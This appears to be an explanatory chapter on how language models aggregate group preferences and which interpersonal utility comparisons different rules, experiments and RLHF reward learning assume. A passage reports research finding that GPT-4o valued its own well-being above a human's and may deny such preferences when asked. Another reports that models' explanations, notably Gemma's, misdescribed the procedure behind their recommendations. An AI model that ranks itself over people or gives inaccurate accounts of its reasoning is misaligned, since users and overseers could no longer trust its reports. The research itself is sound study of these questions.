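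Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, tested four models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters on 1,500 groups each. Each group consisted of four users who had rated 25, 50 or 75 items. The ratings were random numbers from 0 to 100, and the items were identified by number instead of name. For each group, the model recommended ten items and explained its procedure.

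They compared each list with the lists that different rules would produce, using a score that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. Lists in random order scored about 0.67 with 25 items and 0.41 with 75. Each cell below gives figures for 25, 50 and 75 items, in that order.

| Model | Closeness to the sum | Closeness to highest single rating | Explanations that mention averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
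| Llama 3.1 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.77 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.69 | 21%, 41%, 74% |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.86, 0.73, 0.66 | 67%, 86%, 78% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91, 0.82, 0.72 | 0.95, 0.84, 0.72 | 74%, 84%, 79% |
| Phi-4 | 0.91, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.91, 0.81, 0.78 | 97%, 99%, 94% |

Lists from Llama, Mistral and Phi were closest to those based on the sum of the ratings, although with 25 items Phi's were equally close to those based on the highest single rating. Averaging ranks these items the same way as adding, so Phi's explanations roughly match its lists. Gemma's lists were closest to those based on the highest single rating, except with 75 items, when the two rules tied, yet most of its explanations described averaging. The gaps between rules are small, partly because an item with one very high rating also tends to have a high total.

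Some explanations had little to do with any rule. With 25 items, 76 percent of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it, for example by calling the items well liked. With 75 items, 75 percent mentioned similarity between users or items, and 64 percent of Mistral's mentioned diversity, even though the items were only numbers with ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest the models may have been mixing several procedures.

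Another possibility is that Gemma averaged the ratings but made mistakes. A few months earlier, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, had told four small models exactly which rule to apply. Phi-4 found a correct winner in 83 percent of 1,000 groups, a version of Mistral in 73 percent, and versions of Llama and Gemma in 56 percent each. Accuracy fell once there were 100 or more ratings, and every group in the later study had at least 100.

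Across the four models, the highest single rating was the easiest rule to apply, at 82 percent, compared with 62 percent for the sum and 58 percent for maximin. Finding a large number in a list is easier than adding up every item's ratings, so a model that loses track of its sums might well favour items with one very high score. If that happened to Gemma, its explanation would describe the rule it tried to apply but didn't manage to follow in its list.

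The layout of the ratings also affected accuracy. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53 percent of the time when the prompt listed them item by item, but only 24 percent when it listed them person by person, which is how friends in a group chat usually give their preferences.

Gemma's explanations were a poor guide to its recommendations, whether it misdescribed its method or misapplied it. A statement such as "I averaged your ratings" is therefore weak evidence that a model added up people's utilities, and it is safer to check the recommendation against the ratings. Du's results show that larger models make fewer errors on small problems, but a model that calculates accurately may still misdescribe its method.

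Designers can avoid relying on explanations by having ordinary software apply the rules. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) calculated the results of six rules, then used a language model they had trained on people's judgments of earlier recommendations to predict how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find each result. For 16 groups of five people choosing a restaurant, the sum did best in the model's predictions six times, a turn-taking rule four times, maximin and the highest single rating twice each, and the other two rules once each.

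The choice of rule depended on how the group's tastes were distributed. Picking the option with the highest single rating was chosen only for groups with similar tastes, where nobody was likely to hate another person's favourite. In a study with 284 participants, the resulting recommendations had the highest average scores for fairness and consensus, though the overall differences in fairness between methods could have been due to chance. A system like this has no single default rule. If it uses the sum for some groups and maximin for others, its decisions together rely on comparing both gains and levels between people.

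### Compromise and fairness in earlier models

Older experiments tested models on other kinds of group decisions and compared some of the models with people. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments used rules that Du did not.

One of these is the *Nash product*, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked people and language models to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. The proposals differed in how much each group would gain, such as fewer days of waiting for a medical appointment or dollars off the cost of a visit. Suppose one proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101, while another saves each group $51. The first has the higher total (203 to 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201).

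When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. The preference for the product was even stronger when participants saw charts. GPT-4 also favoured the product when the rules disagreed. But in the main set of scenarios, when both rules agreed on a proposal, GPT-4 usually chose that proposal no more often than chance. It is therefore doubtful that GPT-4 consistently followed the product or any rule close to it.

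Ranking options by the product of people's utilities doesn't depend on the relative size of their units. If we divide all of Cal's utilities by ten, every product falls to a tenth and the ranking stays the same. For the flatmates, the products are 0 for the party, 90 for the dinner and 64 for the quiet night, so the dinner wins either way. The ranking does depend on where each person's zero is. Adding 12 to Cal's utilities makes the party win, by 504 to 450 for the dinner. People who choose compromises this way may be weighing proportional gains, so that doubling one group's benefit makes up for halving another's.

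Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested how four models from 2024 divide goods that can't be split. They used ten problems from an earlier study with human participants and asked for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In a simpler example from the paper, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Four possible divisions are appealing for different reasons.

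| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Attraction | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good 1 | good 2 | 45, 40 | no envy | none |
| good 3 | good 1 | 35, 35 | equal outcomes | levels |
| good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | highest minimum | levels |
| goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | 80, 40 | highest total | gains |

A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Each person judges all the shares by their own values, so the test needs no comparison between people. In the first row, the first person prefers good 1 to good 2 and the second prefers good 2 to good 1, so neither envies the other, although good 3 goes to waste. Calling two outcomes equal, however, requires judging that 35 for one person is the same level as 35 for the other.

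People favored equal outcomes more than the models did. In one problem, 33 percent of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o returned it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. Across all the problems, the models more often returned divisions that were envy-free or *efficient*, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

When Hosseini and Khanna had the models choose from a short list of divisions instead of constructing one, GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70 percent of the time in four of the five. Llama and Gemini still hardly ever chose it. Hosseini and Khanna also found that models constructing their own divisions often gave out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, a method that seldom produces equal outcomes.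 For GPT-4o and Claude, then, the apparent default had more to do with how they constructed a division than with which one they treated as fairest, so it doesn't show that they avoided comparing people's levels.

### Allocating work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 language models as allocators. Each hands out sequences of 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller models. The paper treats each question as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more questions counts as better off. It measures efficiency by correct answers relative to cost, and fairness by how evenly the allocator spreads the work, with 1 for a perfectly even spread.

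The allocators' fairness scores ran from 0.415 for GPT-5 to 0.637 for Kimi K2, well below the 0.817 from assigning questions at random. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, but they use "utilitarian" to mean getting the most correct answers for the cost. If a recipient's welfare is the number of questions it receives, each assignment adds one unit of welfare regardless of who receives it. Apart from reassignments after wrong answers, the utilitarian sum would then be the same whether one recipient got all the work or the recipients shared it equally.

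Uneven allocation was not always more efficient, either. GPT-5 spread the work less evenly than DeepSeek-V3, the top scorer overall, but its efficiency was lower, at 44 against 54. A simple program that favoured the recipients with the best past results scored 122. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models that trusted the recipients' initial reputations more than their results. An allocator that misjudges who is productive can appear to favour certain recipients for their own sake.

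The allocations also changed with the instructions, so a default measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. When DeepSeek-V3 had to give its reasons in a single sentence, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points.

### A scale supplied in advance

All these experiments give the model ratings, dollar amounts or task counts on a common scale. In Du's first experiment, the scale from 0 to 10 also had the same stated meaning for both users. A model that adds the ratings uses a comparison already built into the prompt. Du acknowledges that the film experiment also "treats the shared rating scale as comparable across users", although the users rated the films separately and might have had different standards.

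In the conflict case above, suppose the second user gives ratings twice as high as the first would for equally strong feelings. To put the ratings on the same scale, we halve the second user's, to 2, 1, 4.5, 2 and 1. The total for option C falls to 5.5 and the total for D to 6, so D now has the highest total. A model that summed the corrected ratings would choose the same option as one that applied maximin to the original ratings.

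In the example from Hosseini and Khanna, each person's values for the three goods also add up to 100. If everyone's scale runs from getting nothing to getting everything, the sum and the normalised sum rank the divisions identically. A model that picks the highest total may therefore be comparing real gains or giving everyone the same range.

The experiments test what models do with numbers that are already comparable, so they can't show whether a model would have treated the flatmates' words as comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol favored the sum on random ratings, but it could still take Cal's "unbearable" at face value, discount it, or ignore everything except his order of preference.

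### What a model would trade for a life

Other researchers have tested directly how much models value different people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes by replying only "A" or "B". They gave each pair to a model 20 times, half of them in reverse order, and then assigned each outcome a utility, fitted to predict the choices as well as possible.

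To compare lives, they used outcomes that differed in the number of people saved and the country they came from. They fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = aₓ ln N + bₓ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. The exchange rate between lives in two countries comes from the numbers of lives that have equal utility. If a were 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b were 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life would be worth about ten American ones, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

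Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for GPT-4o. The model's choices also placed a higher value on its own well-being than on that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly, which is another difference between a model's self-reports and its choices.

These rates concern the model's own valuations. The model was asked which state of the world it would prefer, and the prompt didn't include anyone else's preferences. An LLM aggregator is supposed to work from other people's preferences. If Ana, Ben and Cal all prefer to give to a charity in the United States, and a model recommends one in Japan because it values Japanese lives more, it violates weak Pareto by putting its own preference above their unanimous one. When the flatmates disagree, it is harder to tell whether the model is using its own preferences, because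 it could favour one of them for reasons unrelated to what that person stands to gain.

It is also unclear how much such valuations guide what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven models and found equally orderly preferences, with fitted utilities predicting 94 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country.

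Offering a more attractive prize made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. Judges who didn't know which prize was on offer preferred the work written for the more attractive one 51.2 percent of the time, with a margin of error that included 50 percent. The models could do better, since they produced the preferred work 77 percent of the time when directly urged to try hard. Their work got worse when success was tied to a harmful outcome, so they didn't simply ignore the prize.

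The finding limits what we can infer from exchange rates, but it concerns how well a model writes, not whom it recommends helping. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice followed the models' measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when answering open-ended questions. Giving donation advice is closer to what an LLM aggregator does than writing an essay for a prize, so a model's own valuations could still affect its recommendations when the people involved come from different countries.

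## Comparisons fixed by a system's design or training

When nobody tells a model which rule to use, we have to infer the rule from its choices. There is less to infer when a system uses a model only to predict how each person would judge each option, and ordinary software combines the predictions with a written formula. We can tell from the formula which comparability class the system needs, but not whether the predicted numbers can support those comparisons.

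### Formulas for predicted agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system of this kind. Small groups of people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and a language model drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. A second model, the *reward model*, used each person's written opinion to score how likely that person was to agree with each statement. The system combined these scores into a group score for each statement and picked the highest, on the assumption that preferences are "cardinal and comparable between participants".

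The group score came from a family of rules with one adjustable number, α, which sets how strongly the rule favours people with low scores:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Three values of α give familiar rules. At 1 and at infinity, the formula stands for the value it approaches.

| α | Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | utilitarian sum (as an average) | cardinal unit comparability |
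| 1 | Nash product | a fixed zero for each person, but no common unit |
| infinity | maximin, which Bakker and colleagues call Rawlsian | ordinal level comparability |

Other positive values of α need ratio-scale full comparability.

The reward model's training supports the sum better than it supports maximin or the Nash product. Each participant rated six statements on a seven-point scale. Bakker and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs, dropped the ties, and trained the reward model to predict which statement in each pair the person had rated higher. This training constrains only the differences between one person's scores. If the model added 5 to all of Cal's scores, its predictions about Cal would be just as accurate. The sum would still pick the same statement, but maximin and the Nash product might not, because they depend on score levels that the training data don't determine.

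Bakker and colleagues compared the three rules, which belong to different comparability classes, in a separate experiment and found no reliable difference in participants' average or lowest agreement ratings. Selecting statements by the sum had already raised both the average and the lowest rating.

Using the seven-point ratings directly in the formula would not have made them comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that people may use the same rating scale differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person might give only scores from 0 to 10 and another only scores from 90 to 100. If both rate every option, this difference in generosity does not change how the options rank by sum, but it still affects maximin. It also affects averages when different people rate different texts. Differences in spread affect even a sum, since someone who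 uses the whole scale outweighs someone who stays between 45 and 55.

They take a sufficient condition for averaging from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. The condition is that everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst and gives those outcomes the same two numbers. For machine translation, researchers could fix the ends of the scale by showing everyone a correct and an incorrect translation. Stories and conversations have no agreed best version, and Friday nights don't either, since the quiet night is Cal's best option and Ana's worst. The normalised sum gives everyone's best and worst options the same two numbers but doesn't require people to agree on which options those are.

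### One threshold for a whole coalition

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a process for larger groups that returns several statements, so that different people can be represented by different ones. A language model predicts how much utility each participant would get from any statement and writes new statements to suit particular participants. Each statement on the final list represents an equal share of the group, to within one person.

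They require the list to satisfy a condition called *balanced justified representation*. With n people and k statements, any group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve its own statement. The condition fails if, for some utility level ϑ, a single statement would give every member of such a group at least ϑ, while each member's assigned statement gives them less than ϑ.

Suppose the process chooses two statements for four people, so any two of them are enough for a violation. Ana's assigned statement is worth 5 to her, and Cal's is worth 2 to him. An alternative would be worth 6 to Ana and 4 to Cal. Both would gain, but this doesn't violate the condition, because the threshold would have to be above 5 and no higher than 4. Now double Cal's utilities, so that his assigned statement is worth 4 and the alternative 8. A threshold of 6 then works for both of them, so the list fails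 the condition. The condition therefore depends on how Cal's level compares with Ana's. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities wouldn't change the result, because the threshold would change with them, so ordinal level comparability is enough.

Under a stricter condition, a list would fail if every member of a large enough coalition preferred the same other statement to the one assigned to them. This condition would require no comparison between people, but Fish and colleagues show that in some cases no list can satisfy it. Their process always finds a list that satisfies the version with a common threshold, provided the model's predictions and new statements are perfect.

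In a trial on abortion policy, 84 of 100 new participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is good evidence that most participants liked their statement. To conclude that they were equally well represented, we would also have to assume that they meant the same thing by those words.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, made the levels explicit: each person's utility for a statement is one of a few shared levels, which could run from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". Their algorithm starts at the top level and looks for a statement that enough people would approve at that level. It adds the statement to the list, sets aside the people it represents, and moves down a level when it finds no more such statements. This method again needs ordinal level comparability.

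GPT-4o predicted the levels from people's own texts, such as drug reviews with the ratings removed. To evaluate the lists, Boehmer and colleagues had GPT-4o score every pairing of a person and a statement from 1 to 6, using a different and more expensive prompt. Their system's average scores on four datasets ranged from 3.39 to 3.87, and it beat four simpler methods on each. Averaging the scores requires comparing gains between people, but the representation condition does not.

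The two GPT-4o scorers correlated only weakly, although both were estimating the same preferences. Errors in these estimates weaken the guarantee. If each predicted level can be wrong by up to β, a coalition's members can end up as much as 2β below the level they could have reached, even when the model writes the best possible statements. On a six-level scale, an error of one level could therefore leave them two levels short. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

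### Likelihoods and rankings

Language models also produce numbers that a designer can use as utilities without asking the model for a score. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They prompt a model with each person's opinion and treat the probability it then gives a text as that person's utility for the text.

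To write a single statement, they search for the text whose lowest log-probability across the group is as high as possible. This is maximin, so it needs ordinal level comparability. They also describe a version that draws a statement at random, with the chances of each statement set to maximise the Nash product of people's expected probabilities. Like any use of the Nash product, this needs no common unit.

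The evidence for the substitution comes from 42 people who had written opinions on abortion and rated five statements each. The model's probabilities tracked each person's ratings better when the prompt included more of their opinion, but even with the full text Blair and Larson call the correlation "somewhat low". This test can show whether the model puts Ana's five statements in roughly the right order, but not whether equal probabilities mean equal agreement for Ana and Cal, as maximin assumes. If Cal's opinion is short and vague, a model prompted with it might give every statement a low probability, and maximin would then favour Cal even if he was quite content.

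Blair and Larson's search did much better than earlier systems at raising the lowest score, but the measure of success was based on the same kind of probability that guided the search. We would need ratings from the people themselves to know whether the least satisfied person was any happier.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does not compare utilities between people. It drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree about politics, and *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes its two rounds of voting. The system generates 16 drafts, predicts how each group member would rank them, and selects a winner using the Schulze method. It repeats this process until it has four winners. The members then rank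 those four themselves, and the Schulze method determines the final statement.

The Schulze method compares options two at a time by majority and has a procedure for settling cycles. It uses only rankings, so the Habermas Machine needs only ordinal noncomparability and is subject to the limits that Arrow's theorem places on such rules. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system that also uses the Schulze method, with AI representatives writing and ranking the statements on people's behalf.

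### Noise as a unit of utility

Most people use general chatbots, which have no written rule for combining preferences. Developers usually train these chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They fit a reward model to the choices that many people, called annotators, make between pairs of answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that earn higher rewards.

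The usual link between choices and utilities is the *Bradley–Terry model*. In the version that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out, a person's utility for each option gets a random disturbance, and the person picks whichever option comes out higher. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the person picks a over b with probability

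1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = (u(a) − u(b)) / τ

Here τ is the size of the noise in the person's choices. When d is 0, the person picks each option half the time. When d is 2, the person picks option a about 88 percent of the time, and when d is 4, about 98 percent.

Choices reveal d but not the two quantities it is made from, because doubling both a person's utilities and the noise leaves every choice probability the same. If Cal nearly always picks the quiet night over the party, he may care a great deal, or he may care a little and choose very consistently.

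Comparing gains between people requires an added assumption about the noise. The simplest is that τ is the same for everyone, so that one unit of noise is worth the same to Ana as to Cal. This gives cardinal unit comparability but doesn't make levels comparable, because the formula contains only differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common alternative in which each annotator has a separate parameter for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward. That works if all annotators share one reward function, because only noise can then make some of them more consistent than others. If they also differ in what they want, the data can't separate those differences from differences in noise.

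Noise probably doesn't measure importance, even for one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two corrections to a chatbot's answer, one that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally large.

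### When the majority wins and when the sum does

Suppose 60 percent of annotators favour answer a over answer b with d = 2, and the other 40 percent favour b with d = 4. On average, b is ahead by 0.4, since 0.4 × 4 is 1.6 and 0.6 × 2 is 1.2. The first group picks a 88.1 percent of the time and the second group 1.8 percent of the time, so the overall share of choices for a is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

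Annotators therefore choose option a 53.6 percent of the time, and a reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives it the higher reward. In another case, everyone's choices have ten times as much noise, but their utilities are the same.

| Noise | d for the 60% who favour a | d for the 40% who favour b | Average d | Share choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.4 in favour of b | 53.6% |
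| Ten times as much | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 in favour of b | 49.0% |

With more noise, b wins because of the shape of the curve that turns d into a probability. Near zero, the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so the share choosing a is about one half plus a quarter of the average d. In the second row that gives 0.5 − 0.01, or 49 percent, and the choices nearly follow the sum of the d values. Far from zero, the curve is nearly flat, so a stronger preference barely changes the probability, and large differences count almost as votes. If the 40 percent had d = 40 with the original noise, the share choosing a would still be 52.8 percent.

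The data also don't determine which answer has the higher total utility, because different combinations of utility difference and noise can produce exactly the same choices. If everyone has a utility difference of 2, with noise of 1 for the group whose d is 2 and noise of one half for the group whose d is 4, then a has the higher average utility by 0.4. If everyone instead has noise of 1, the 40 percent have a utility difference of 4, and b is ahead by 0.4.

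### Reward learning as a voting rule

With more than two answers, fitting a reward model can amount to using a version of the Borda count, a familiar voting rule. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any reward. The fitted rewards then rank the answers by how often each would win against a randomly drawn alternative. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out more generally that the training loss acts as an implicit aggregation rule.

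Because annotators choose with some noise, this version of Borda still partly reflects how strongly they feel. Suppose the flatmates choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the utilities in the original table, and every pair of options comes up equally often. The table below gives the share of comparisons that each option wins.

| Noise, in points of utility | Party | Dinner | Quiet night |
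|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.4% | 53.6% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 56.2% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 48.7% |

With little noise, the order matches the ordinary Borda count and the party wins, while with a lot of noise it matches the utilitarian sum and the dinner wins. In the middle row, the party beats the dinner head to head, by 50.3 percent to 49.7 percent, but the dinner wins overall because it does slightly better against the quiet night.

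Some developers first replace each set of annotators' choices with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Copeland's rule doesn't use strength of preference, so it needs only each annotator's ranking and no comparison of utility between annotators (ordinal noncomparability).

### Proposed corrections

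Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take average utility as the goal and show how standard reward learning misses it. When differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the reward model recovers a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight depends on p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is the probability that the person picks a given one of the two answers. For a single comparison, p(1 − p) is 0.105 if the person's utilities for the two answers differ by 2, and 0.018 if they differ by 4, so people with firm preferences get much less weight.

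Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes the training objective to fit the reward model to the majority's choice on each pair, whatever the majority's size. This recovers the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are symmetric, with as many people a given distance above it as below. In simulations based on real survey respondents, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But the departures aren't symmetric in the example with 60 and 40 percent, and the estimator would still choose a. Aouad and colleagues also model everyone's choices as equally noisy, so the average they aim to recover already uses noise as the common unit.

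Another approach is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get one answer instead of another. Whitfill and Slocum gathered more than 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, so the amounts contain information about strength of preference that choices leave out.

Whitfill and Slocum put the annotators on one scale by dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This leaves the relative sizes of one person's amounts unchanged, but it determines how gains to different people trade off. An annotator whose amounts run from $1 to $5 has the same influence as one whose amounts are exactly ten times as large. As with the normalised sum, the method takes no interpersonal comparison as input but still trades gains between people at a fixed rate. Whitfill and Slocum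 say they are serving a single preference, the developer's, so for them the step only calibrates their measurements. In a system meant to serve the annotators, it would be a decision about how much each person's gains count.

Developers could also estimate each person's utilities separately and choose openly how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) develops several ways to do this. One maximises a weighted sum of utilities, which requires cardinal unit comparability. Another protects whoever benefits least. It measures each person's welfare as the gain over choosing between the options at random, so it also compares gains, unlike maximin over levels. A third holds a separate vote on each decision and uses only the direction of each person's preference. People therefore can't gain influence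 by exaggerating, and ordinal noncomparability is enough.

The problem of noise remains even when each person is estimated separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model fixes the noise at the same value for everyone, so equal weights in the sum still treat one unit of noise as the same benefit to each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) avoids this by turning each person's estimated rewards into a ballot and counting the ballots with a voting rule such as Borda or Copeland, but the ballots don't distinguish a mild preference from a desperate one.

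Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility any method must give up if it sees only noisy choices. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise, and write β for 1/τ. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee an average utility closer to the best possible than a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

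With β = 5, the best answer could be about 2.5 times as good on average as the one the method selects. The proof uses a small minority who care intensely about one answer and a large majority who slightly prefer all the others. The groups are sized so that choices between any two answers split evenly. Pooled choices therefore can't show that the minority's favourite has by far the highest average.

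Nash learning achieves this bound by looking for a random mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its losses can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. Nash learning uses only how often people choose one answer over another. But Gölz and colleagues judge it by average utility on a scale that is the same for everyone, so the case for it still depends on comparing different people's utilities.

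### From annotators to flatmates

All these results concern how training combines annotators' judgments of answers. An LLM aggregator instead combines the conflicting preferences of the people described in the request. Suppose annotators read the flatmates' messages and all prefer an answer that recommends the quiet night, because they feel sorry for Cal. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and the utilitarian sum would all give that answer the highest reward. A model trained on those rewards could appear to follow maximin. If the annotators liked compromises, the same training objective could produce a model that recommends the dinner.

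Further steps separate the objective from the recommendation. The reward model has to generalise from a small number of comparisons to requests that no annotator saw. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a chatbot that shares them. If training pushes hard towards high rewards, a small difference between two rewards can cause a large shift in which answer the chatbot gives.

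We therefore can't infer how a model will treat a group's statements from the model's training objective alone. If a developer used Bradley–Terry rewards, we know something about how training settled the annotators' disagreements, but not whether the model will treat Cal's "unbearable" as a large loss, a low level or just a last-place ranking. Evidence for that has to come from the model's recommendations to groups, such as the default choices that Du recorded.

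## Testing for comparability assumptions by rewording statements

Most of the numerical changes that separate the rules, such as dividing Cal's utilities by ten, have counterparts in ordinary language. An experimenter can reword a flatmate's statement, ask the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. Software testers use this method when they don't know the right output in advance. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect, or none, and check the result. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many such checks, including swapping first names and surnames or adding an irrelevant sentence, neither of which should alter the answer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests a similar approach, treating a whole AI system as a voting rule and checking its behaviour against the conditions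 of social choice theory.

No published study appears to have run all of these tests on verbal statements, so they are a proposal. Du gave models numbers rather than statements. Lukk used written requests for money but varied the names and the causes of need, not how strongly people expressed themselves. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how reliably small models combine written opinions.

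### Wording the changes

The statements have to express how strongly each person prefers an answer, as well as which answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person only says which of two answers they prefer, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. A rule that protects the worse off would treat those two populations differently.

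Suppose the flatmates use grades that correspond to the numbers in their original table: "unbearable" is 0, "tolerable" 3, "fine" 4, "pleasant" 5, "good" 6 and "great" 7. Ana calls the party great, the dinner good and the quiet night fine. Ben calls them good, pleasant and fine, and Cal calls them unbearable, tolerable and fine. For some tests they also need "excellent" for 8, "wonderful" for 9 and "perfect" for 10.

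| Test | Sample wording | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer speaker | Cal: "A quiet night is fine, a dinner is almost as good, and a party is only slightly worse." | Cal's utilities become 3.6, 3.9 and 4 |
| Happier speaker | Cal: "I'd enjoy anything this week. A party would be good, a dinner wonderful and a quiet night perfect." | Cal's utilities become 6, 9 and 10 |
| High grades stretched | In all statements, "pleasant" becomes "good", "good" becomes "excellent" and "great" becomes "perfect" | 5, 6 and 7 become 6, 8 and 10 |
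| Low grades squeezed | In all statements, "tolerable" becomes "almost fine" | 3 becomes 3.6 |
| Third option | Cal now calls the quiet night "barely tolerable" | Cal's utility for the quiet night falls from 4 to 2 |
| Names swapped | Cal's name goes on Ana's statement and Ana's on Cal's | none |
| Repeat | The identical prompt again | none |

The calmer wording preserves Cal's ranking and the three-to-one ratio between his two gaps. The happier wording raises all his utilities by 6. Stretching or squeezing the grades changes the gaps but preserves the order of everyone's levels, because the same replacement applies to all three flatmates. Only Cal uses "tolerable", but the replacement would also change Ana's and Ben's statements if they used it.

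A model that reads the words as intended and follows one of four rules exactly should give the following results. In the third-option test, the result is whether the party or the dinner ranks higher.

| Test | Majority voting | Utilitarian sum | Maximin | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original statements | party | dinner | quiet night | party |
| Calmer speaker | party | changes to party | quiet night | party |
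| Happier speaker | party | dinner | changes to party | party |
| High grades stretched | party | changes to party | quiet night | party |
| Low grades squeezed | party | dinner | quiet night | changes to dinner |
| Third option: party or dinner? | party, as before | dinner, as before | dinner, as before | changes from party to dinner |
| Names swapped | party | dinner | quiet night | party |
| Repeat | party | dinner | quiet night | party |

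The normalised sum changes in the third-option test because the dinner becomes Cal's favourite. The dinner then counts as 1 for him instead of 0.75, which raises its total from 1.92 to 2.17, above the party's 2.

This test requires a full ranking from the model because maximin's winner also changes, from the quiet night to the dinner. It changes only because the quiet night has become worse for Cal. Maximin still ranks the dinner above the party, so it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

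The predictions for the sum depend on the values the model assigns to the grades. Before any rewording, the sum is higher for the dinner than for the party only if the gap between unbearable and tolerable is larger than the gaps between great and good and between good and pleasant combined. A study would therefore need many groups with different statements. It would also need replacement words that are far apart in meaning, since the model that Tabach tested gave the same number for "slightly" and "somewhat".

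### Controlling the answers

Models may avoid choosing when asked an open question. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received conflicting instructions from two personas with equal authority. They sided with one persona in 45 percent of responses, compromised in 30 percent and wrote a separate answer for each persona in 23 percent. A compromise such as a party that ends early would not fit the predictions, so the prompt should ask only for a ranking of the three options.

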